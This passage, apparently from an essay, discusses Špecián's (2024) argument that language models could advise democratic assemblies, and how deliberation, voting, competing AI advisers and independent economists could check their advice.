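A legislature may be one of the better places for an AI to give its verdicts. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) asks whether language models could advise democratic assemblies better than human experts. He thinks they could make expertise more available, and argues for introducing them carefully. Deliberation and voting already protect assemblies from bad human advice, and he expects them to give similar protection against bad machine advice. He suggests that several AI advisers could debate each other and submit dissenting opinions.

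An assembly consults an adviser to hear the adviser's conclusions, so a strictly neutral AI would be of limited use to it. Members debating the minimum wage would also have ways to test an AI's conclusions that an ordinary chatbot user mostly lacks. They could ask for separate estimates for $12, $15 and $20, call economists to criticise them, and delay the vote if the AI and the economists disagreed about something that could be checked.

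Voting is a weaker safeguard if every member has adopted the same AI's estimate. AI advisers from several companies would still share many errors, so the assembly should also pay some economists to do their own analysis and publish it when they disagree with the AIs.
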